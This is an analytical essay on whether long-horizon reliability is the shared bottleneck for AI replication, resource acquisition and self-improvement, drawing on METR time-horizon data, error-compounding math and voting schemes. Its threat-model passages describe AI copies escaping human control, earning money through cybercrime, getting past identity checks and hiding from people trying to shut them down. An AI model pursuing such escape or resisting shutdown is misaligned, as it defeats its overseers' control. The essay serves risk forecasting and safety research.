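# Long-horizon reliability as the shared requirement of replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement in AI

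## What is a keystone capability, and why might long-horizon reliability lie behind every one?

Long-horizon reliability is the ability to complete a task of many dependent steps correctly, by avoiding errors or repairing them in time. It has become important in artificial intelligence (AI) because of agents, which are AI models that repeatedly act through tools and receive the results before acting again. People use agents to write software, analyse data and operate websites, and a single job can take a hundred actions or more, many of which build on earlier ones.

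A keystone capability is one that would let an AI system acquire the other capabilities it lacks. Such capabilities worry researchers less for the harm they do directly than for what an AI system could gain through them. The three usual candidates are replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on more computers without human help; resource acquisition, in which it gains money, computing power or access that it can use for its own aims; and self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Each looks like a long task in which a great deal can go wrong, so perhaps all three depend on long-horizon reliability, and the length of task an AI can complete may be the best guide to when they will arrive.

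*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop by which an agent works. A program called a scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal and the kinds of action open to it. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold executes the command, adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, and sends the prompt back. The model therefore chooses each step while reading a record of the earlier ones. A mistake stays in that record and can mislead the model at every later step, though the record may also contain signs of the mistake that the model could notice. The simplest scaffold in the study dropped the oldest actions once the record outgrew the model's reading limit, which could remove those signs too.

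### Capabilities that bring other capabilities

A tester can try to find out whether a model can help design a weapon by giving it the task, some tools and a budget, and seeing how far it gets. Kinniment and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), explain why this procedure is inadequate for a model with a keystone capability. Suppose a system can spread copies of itself outside human control. The tester then has to ask what it might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money to increase their numbers, fine-tune themselves, write better scaffolds and possibly train more advanced successors. They could also work on their weaknesses, including weapons design. A test that found the original model harmless is therefore weak evidence that the population of copies would be harmless.

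Self-improvement is the oldest of the three candidates. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument doesn't address how long the design work takes or how many steps it has. By defining the machine as better at everything, he also assumed it was reliable.

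In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "cognitive superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The keystone idea is explicit here, since an AI with a few narrow skills might use them to produce others, as when a system that is strong at AI research builds itself social skills. Bostrom's bar is far higher than the one in current debates, because a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Strategizing, the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, is hard to imagine in a system that cannot keep working reliably toward a goal over a long period.

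Replication and resource acquisition came in together, in the 2023 work from ARC Evals. Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
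- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The threshold excludes stealing the weights from a developer so that it would still be useful after a leak. The list contains all three candidates, and its last item is error correction, which means noticing an error and undoing its effects before it ruins the task.

Later work divides these capabilities differently. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats obtaining resources as one of four components of replication, along with obtaining the weights, deploying them on new computers and keeping hold of those computers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put more weight on hacking and deception in its version, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The candidates therefore overlap, and a test of one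 is often partly a test of another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still names autonomous replication and agents' improvement of their own scaffolds among the precursors to track when assessing loss of control. It treats the results so far as evidence about components, which is not enough to show that current systems could escape control altogether.

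### The argument in five premises

Researchers usually express the length of task an AI can complete as a time horizon. This is the task length at which an agent has a stated predicted chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take, and agents often finish much sooner. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and later models have much longer ones.

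With that measure in hand, the suspicion about a common root becomes an argument:

1. Replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement are each a project of many dependent steps.
2. An uncorrected error usually ruins the project.
3. Nothing cheap makes up for unreliable steps.
4. Long-horizon reliability is largely one ability across kinds of work.
5. Long-horizon reliability is the binding requirement: among the things each candidate needs, it is the one still missing when the others are in place.

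If all five hold, task length decides when the candidates arrive, and anyone who tracks it has an early warning for all of them.

Several authors make parts of this argument. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, come closest to making it for self-improvement. They arrange three goals for engineering agents in what they call a strict "dependency hierarchy". An agent must be reliable before it can run for long periods, because otherwise its errors compound and corrupt its memory. It must be able to run for long periods before it can safely improve itself, because it has to keep and weigh the evidence for each change. Their position paper is mainly about engineering, with danger as a background concern, and they derive the ordering from control theory without measuring it.

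For replication, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours with an estimated requirement of weeks, which it credits to METR. For self-improvement, METR researcher David Rein gave a comparable number on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that at a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, METR would be a lot more concerned that AI could speed up AI research. He called this a heuristic and added that METR did not really know. METR also reports a single horizon figure when it assesses a model for both automated AI research and rogue replication. None of these sources argues for all five premises. The full argument is a hypothesis to test, and it can fail at any of the five.

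In premise 1, a project is long in the relevant sense when its steps depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Setting up a copy of an AI system on a rented server seems at least partly like this, because the agent needs an account before it can rent the machine, and the machine before it can install anything. Earning money is a less clear case, because an agent that botches one small freelance job loses one fee, and the next customer may never hear of it.

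A run of more than a hundred actions from the 2023 tests illustrates premise 2. Kinniment and colleagues asked a GPT-4 agent to obtain a student's Harvard login through a phishing email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails. The agent handed the background research to a copy of itself but left the Harvard affiliation out of the instructions, and the copy researched a different person with the same name. The agent then personalised its email with the wrong person's details. The model could write the email, but the earlier omission had already spoiled it. Across the study's twelve tasks, the agents often made plausible plans and carried out many single steps, then failed at the difficulties that came up in complex tasks. Those models are long obsolete, so the example illustrates a way of failing but is not evidence of how often agents fail this way now.

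### Avoiding errors and repairing them

How demanding this requirement is depends on how "uncorrected" is read. On a strong reading, an agent must complete the whole project without a serious mistake. That would be very hard, because a project may have a thousand steps, each a chance to make one. On a weaker reading, the agent may make any number of mistakes, provided that it notices and undoes each one before the damage is permanent.

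The weaker version is much easier to believe but much less informative, because nearly every difficult human project goes wrong repeatedly and has to be fixed, and we would expect the same of AI projects. The two versions also lead to different forecasts. If agents must avoid errors, the candidate capabilities won't arrive until models perform single steps almost perfectly. If agents only need to repair their errors, a mediocre model might be enough, provided it has good tests, keeps good notes and routinely reads its own error messages. It would be a mistake to defend the alarming barrier in the first version by pointing to the plausibility of the second.

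Wang and colleagues draw on control theory's distinction between open-loop and closed-loop systems. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the output, so disturbances accumulate without limit unless the controlled system is stable on its own. A closed-loop controller uses the output to correct its actions. In the simplest form, the correction is u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), where r is the target, y the actual output and K the strength of the response, so a larger error produces a larger correction. An agent sees the result of every action, so it can close the loop, but it may fail to. Language models tend to repeat their earlier plan as if the new result had never come in, which Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness.

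Repair also works only when a mistake can be undone. An agent can revert a bad change to a program, but it cannot recall a payment sent to the wrong account or undo a suspicious login that has already alerted a security team. How much the weaker version helps an AI system therefore depends on the project, and could easily differ between training a better model and hiding from the people who want to shut the system down.

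Premise 3 rules out easy fixes, such as having a second model check the work, trying again, or running several copies and keeping the best result. Some respectable earlier work counts against this premise. Good remarked in 1965 that the brain is extremely efficient even though neurons are not fully reliable, and attributed this partly to redundancy. Wang and colleagues trace the ambition to build reliable systems out of unreliable parts to Qian Xuesen's *Engineering Cybernetics* of 1954, and think language models are the kind of unreliable part Qian had in mind. But they also describe failures that no outside signal can correct because they arise from the agent's own way of working, such as when it repeats the same action in a loop or its reasoning drifts away from the original task, and a checker with the same fault will not catch them.

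On premise 4, using one number to forecast all three candidates makes sense only if the ability it measures carries over from one kind of work to another. Rein gives a reason to think it might. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so task length leaves out much of the difficulty that comes from knowledge, and what remains may be closer to "agency", or to the number of actions a task requires. Rein is cautious about this claim. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

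### Shared and binding requirements

Even if the first four premises are true, it does not follow that task length decides when AI systems gain the three candidate capabilities. Replication, resource acquisition and self-improvement also need electricity, and a power cut at the wrong moment could ruin any of them. Yet nobody calls electricity the keystone or forecasts dangerous AI from the output of power stations alone, because AI systems that lack these capabilities already have electricity. Electricity is a shared requirement but not the binding one, which is the requirement still missing when the others are in place.

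Suppose a capability has n indispensable requirements, which AI systems meet at dates t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The capability then arrives at the latest of these dates, max(t₁, …, tₙ). Premises 1 to 4 imply only that long-horizon reliability is one of the requirements for each candidate. The conclusion follows only if it is also the last requirement met for all three, which is what premise 5 adds. Premise 5 can be true for a while and then stop being true, because once agents are reliable enough for a given project, further growth in task length brings that project no closer.

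Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Rein on this point. If recursive self-improvement needs five abilities, Filan said, there is a huge difference between an AI with four of them and an AI with all five, and a benchmark that covers only some of them could mislead. Rein thought the worry was legitimate, but answered that performance on a varied enough set of tasks should correlate with the abilities the set leaves out. This answer defends premise 5, but it equally expresses a hope about premise 4.

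The 2025 evidence is ambiguous about whether long-horizon reliability is what AI needs to replicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* measures the distance to replication in weeks of task length, but it also locates the remaining gap in passing identity checks, setting up lasting deployments, and getting past realistic security. Keeping a deployment running seems to require long-horizon reliability, but faking an identity document seems to be a separate skill that an agent would not obviously gain by staying on course for longer.

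However, a defender of premise 5 could reasonably reply that an agent able to work towards a goal for weeks does not have to pass the identity check. It can look for a provider that asks for no documents, pay a person to open the account, or practise until its forgeries improve. On this view, long-horizon reliability is itself a keystone capability, because an agent that has it can acquire the other things on the list, and the separate dates t₁ to tₙ move towards a single date. The fourth ability in the 2023 definition, dropping a failed strategy for another, is a small-scale version of this idea. The reply depends on the assumption that effort can get round the obstacle. Rein mentioned an obstacle that effort might not overcome. AI research requires computing power and data as well as labour, and if labour cannot substitute for these, a shortage of chips could still hold up a laboratory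 with any number of AI researchers.

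## How quickly do small errors ruin a long task?

Premise 2, that an uncorrected error usually ruins a project, becomes simple arithmetic in its strictest form. Suppose a task has n steps, and every step has the same chance e of going wrong, which is the per-step error rate. Suppose also that errors strike independently of one another and that any one of them is fatal. The agent then has to get every step right. It has a chance of 1 − e of doing so on one step, (1 − e)² on two, and on the whole task

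P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The agent succeeds half the time when (1 − e)^n = 0.5, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the 50% point is at about 0.69/e steps. By the same calculation, the 80% point is at about 0.22/e steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | 80% point | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 2 steps | 7 steps |
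| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right sounds dependable, yet it fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks and almost every 1,000-step task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also derives this formula and shows that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish, though people usually cite the formula as bad news for AI agents. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to the task length a model can complete half the time, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps. Each doubling of that length requires halving the error rate, so accuracy has to go from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, and so on. On a test of single steps, progress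 would therefore appear to peter out while the length of task the model can finish grew exponentially.

Any of the assumptions could fail in real work. Steps differ in difficulty, one error can make the next more likely, and an agent may correct a mistake before it does harm.

### A half-life for AI agents

It is hard to apply the formula directly because nobody knows how many steps a software task has. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by measuring length in skilled-human time, as METR does. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from the statistics of survival. For an agent, this is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls off like the radioactivity of an isotope:

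P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. In this model, a task has the same chance of success however it is divided, so an hour-long task can be treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the model, the horizon for any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), where h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the half-life, the 90% horizon about 1/7 and the 99% horizon about 1/70. An agent with a half-life of four hours would manage 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes.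 Its half-life would have to double about six times for its 99% horizon to reach four hours. Ord estimated that this would take roughly four years, using the seven-month doubling time that METR had then measured. Faster growth would shorten the wait in proportion.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable parameter. He compared plotted curves and did not run a formal statistical test. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 3.9, while a constant hazard predicts 3.1. Ord thought noise could account for the difference. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that supplied the data, reports that 80% horizons across models were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, a ratio of about 5, which is further from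 the prediction.

The human results fit a constant hazard less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. Their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper predicts 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours, so the gap is larger than the paper suggests.) Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier failures. He notes that the gap could also arise because the graph pools people of different skill, and a mixture of fast and slow decays falls off more slowly than a single decay.

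### A hazard that falls with length

In a blog post, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, it is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. The hazard rises over time if k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as it does for people who have survived infancy. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for humans, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

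Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical k for AI agents at about 0.6, with little change from one generation to the next. If k stays the same while h grows, all the horizons lengthen in proportion. Ord had counted it in favour of a constant hazard that the 50% and 80% horizons grew similarly, but this is equally compatible with a falling hazard.

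The formula gives these success rates for agents with the same 50% horizon:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, an agent completes a task of twice its 50% horizon 35% of the time, compared with 25% in Ord's first model, which assumed a constant hazard. At ten times the horizon, its chance of success is about sixty times higher than in that model, though still poor. On short tasks it fails more often than the first model predicted. Its 99% horizon shrinks from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to less than 1/1,000, which for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours means a drop from ten minutes to 37 seconds. An AI system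 that needed only one success out of many long attempts would therefore do better than the constant-hazard model suggests, while one that could not tolerate a single failure would do worse.

METR records whether an attempt passed, and the curves compare tasks of different lengths, so none of these analyses measures how the hazard changes within a run. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are nearly impossible to separate in the data.

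A mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the same curve, because the hazard can appear to fall steeply even when it is constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Over the whole set, 27% of attempts fail in the first hour of task length. By the seventeenth hour, only about 4% of the surviving attempts fail per hour, because nearly all of them are at the easier tasks.

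METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences between tasks are large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, an agent that tried each task six times would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. Success at this length therefore seems to depend more on the task than on luck at any one step.

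METR fits a logistic curve, rather than Ord's or Hamilton's, to the logarithm of task length. This gives P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. The two curves agree closely in the middle of the range and diverge at the ends, where there is little data. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. In a note on the limitations of its measure, METR (2026) estimates that settling the matter would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. For now, the 99% horizon, which matters most for work where failure has serious consequences, is largely unknown.

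### The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6

Comparing a single agent's 50% and 80% horizons is one way to check these models. The 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon under a constant hazard, and 6.6 times under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is a useful case because its horizon is long but still below 16 hours, the point above which METR considers measurements from this set of tasks unreliable. In a study of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the 50% horizon as 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its figures put the 80% horizon at about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a ratio of about 10.

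Both predictions are too low, and a Weibull curve would need a k of about 0.5 to match. The ratio was also high for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. Ord had expected this model to have a human-like k and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to that of other AI agents.

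The ratio is less reliable than it looks, however. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements, and a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours, the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, and the ratio dropped to about 4. Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve. METR's rough correction for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the 50% horizon alone runs from 5 to 66 hours.

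All of these ratios are above 3.1, so a constant hazard across METR's tasks is hard to defend. However, the measurements are too rough to tell which curve should replace it.

### Failing at steps that are easy

When an agent fails a software task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or made a mistake while carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only mistakes in execution were possible. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the model only had to carry out the steps correctly.

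The study tested the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families of open models on 100 sequences each, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than its first-turn accuracy suggested. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required. In separate tests, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of them, but they had trouble keeping track of a total while doing both.

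The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could be because the record of the conversation was getting longer, because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, lost almost no accuracy with a long, correct record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

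Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier mistakes make it more error-prone, matters only when errors are repairable. If any error is fatal, the task is already lost before self-conditioning begins. Length, however, raises the hazard even in a run with no errors. The apparent conflict with Hamilton's falling hazard may arise because Sinha and colleagues kept every step equally hard, while METR's tasks vary widely in difficulty.

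When the Qwen3 models used a mode, trained by reinforcement learning, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have taught the models to complete the task correctly instead of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model work on each new turn afresh. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step, without this kind of training, did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

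Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not add up more than six words. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 handled 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Yet its 50% horizon on METR's tasks was only a little over two hours, which suggests that slips in routine steps did not limit its performance there.

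Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but far from sufficient for real long-horizon work. To check whether self-conditioning also happens outside their own experiments, they reviewed another team's annotated failures of agents on more realistic tests. About 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These percentages depend on subjective judgments about what went wrong.

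### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), tested one of the same models, Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate instead if it had seen the code before.

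The parts of the job failed at different rates, which a single per-step error rate would have hidden. In 20 runs the model never got the counter wrong, and its errors in processing the current record stayed at around 0.4% per step. Its hazard for errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of that increase came from the design, since only the second half contained the codes that the model had to remember over the longest distances.

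When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval replaced the counter in the record once with a value ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value and never corrected it, so every later result was wrong even though each step correctly added one.

Other work from 2026 finds that earlier errors in the context still mislead newer models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight kinds of reasoning task. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the models' new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026), whose tests include Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that bad answers in the conversation can lead a model to make mistakes even on problems it would otherwise confidently get right. *Evaluating LLM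 Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separated the effects of length and earlier errors within long answers and found, as Sinha and colleagues had, that each does harm by itself.

This makes the Qwen3 reasoning models' immunity to their own earlier errors look less general. In the running-total task, a model can look up the next word without consulting its old answers, and the reasoning models did ignore them. A failed attempt at the problem a model is trying to solve is harder to ignore, and an agent on a real project has to keep the record of what it has done.

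### Good runs and derailed runs

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding of errors is a useful baseline but not an established law. Some of the papers it covers find that coding agents show warning signs before they fail, which shouldn't happen if each failure is independent of what came before. The survey finds no general theory of how agents fail on long tasks.

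Vending-Bench, a test from 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. If small errors only accumulated, one might expect all runs to get gradually worse. The breakdowns had no clear connection with the model reaching the limit on how much text it can read at once. Chen and colleagues infer that long runs tend to either go well or derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet predict what sets off a derailment. Self-conditioning would help explain this pattern, since errors in a run make further errors more likely, while a run without errors tends to stay that way. However, the evidence for the pattern comes largely from one benchmark and from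 models that are now old.

If runs do divide in this way, an average error rate can be badly misleading. Suppose a model attempts a 100-step task ten times, completing nine runs without error and getting every step wrong after the halfway point in the other. The average error rate is 5% per step, which gives a 0.6% success rate under the compounding formula, but the actual success rate is 90%.

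## Can checking, retries and extra copies make up for unreliable steps?

Premise 3 says that nothing makes up for unreliable steps without using a lot of extra resources. Computer engineering had a competing idea long before AI agents existed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method was to give the same input to three identical machines and accept the result that at least two of them produced.

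If each machine is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) and all three with probability e³. Adding these gives

P(majority wrong) = 3e² − 2e³

An error rate of 1% therefore falls to about 0.03%. If a single error ends the task, the task length that an agent can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, a more than thirtyfold increase for three times the work.

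In von Neumann's machines, the component that counted the votes could fail too. If it errs with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³), so the result can never be more reliable than the counter. AI agents have an advantage because an ordinary program can compare short answers almost without error. The advantage shrinks when the answers are long texts and another model has to judge whether they agree.

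Redundancy also required a lot of extra hardware in 1952. In von Neumann's more practical design, a bundle of lines carried each signal, and special components repeatedly pushed the lines of a bundle back towards agreement. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and parts that failed 0.5% of the time. To run for eight hours between errors, it would have needed about 14,000 copies of everything, which he called impractical with the technology of the day. But once redundancy works at all, adding a little more greatly improves reliability. With 25% more copies, the computer would have been 1,600 times more reliable.

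These figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from something that affects all three runs, such as a misleading instruction. Voting removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the error rate stays just above 0.5%. The 50% point drops back to about 137 steps, and using a thousand runs instead of three would barely raise it.

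Von Neumann's design shuffled the lines between stages because a machine could otherwise store its mistakes and keep repeating them. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part's error rate stays the same whatever its inputs and history. Language models clearly violate that assumption, because they make more errors when the record already contains some.

### A million steps without an error

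Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to produce the whole solution by themselves almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

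The system, called MAKER, used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning mode, for every move. Each call supplied the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Because no call included the longer history, an error in one call could not affect the next unless it changed the position.

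For each move, MAKER collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. Even with an error rate of 10%, a lead of eight votes would give about a 98% chance of getting through all million moves. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't need many more votes per step than short ones.

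Splitting the task this finely is essential. If each call had to produce several moves, two answers would agree only if every move matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would then grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, on the theory that both were signs of confusion. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but when the researchers kept such answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent.

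The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, though one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and proposed an illegal move. If the model had misread the list more often than it read it correctly, more votes would only have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

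This is enough to refute premise 3 as a general claim. A model that slips about once in a thousand steps can complete a million of them, usually at the price of three answers per step. But the puzzle is a very favourable case. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, every step had one right answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. The position of the disks also contained nearly everything the next call needed, whereas the next step in a software project may depend on the reasons for a decision made hundreds of steps earlier. (A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle, although this doesn't affect the point about language models.)

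Meyerson and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a plan, and they leave it as a central open question which important tasks can be broken up in this way. In a preliminary experiment, agents that also voted on how to divide the task multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% success. That is progress towards handling unfamiliar tasks, but multiplication also has small steps and a single right answer.

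### Mistakes that copies share

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the correlation between language models' errors. They asked 28 models to approve or reject cases with known answers, such as whether a program was correct or whether the evidence supported a claim. A correlation of 0 means that the voters err independently, and 1 means that they act as a single voter. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. Open models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

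In the simplest version of their theory, even an infinitely large majority has the error rate

P(majority wrong) = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong together about 14% of the time. If the same correlation held for the steps of a long task, which nobody has shown, voters with 99% accuracy would have a joint error rate of about 0.13%. The 50% point would then be around 520 steps with any number of voters, compared with 2,300 for three voters who err independently.

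Resampling one model was nearly useless in this study, yet it was all that MAKER did. The two results probably differ because the models made different kinds of error. GPT-4.1 mini could make nearly every move correctly, and its occasional slips fell in different places each time, so voting worked well against them. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both runs. But a model that accepts a common misconception will usually accept it again when asked again, so voting is a poor remedy for that kind of error.

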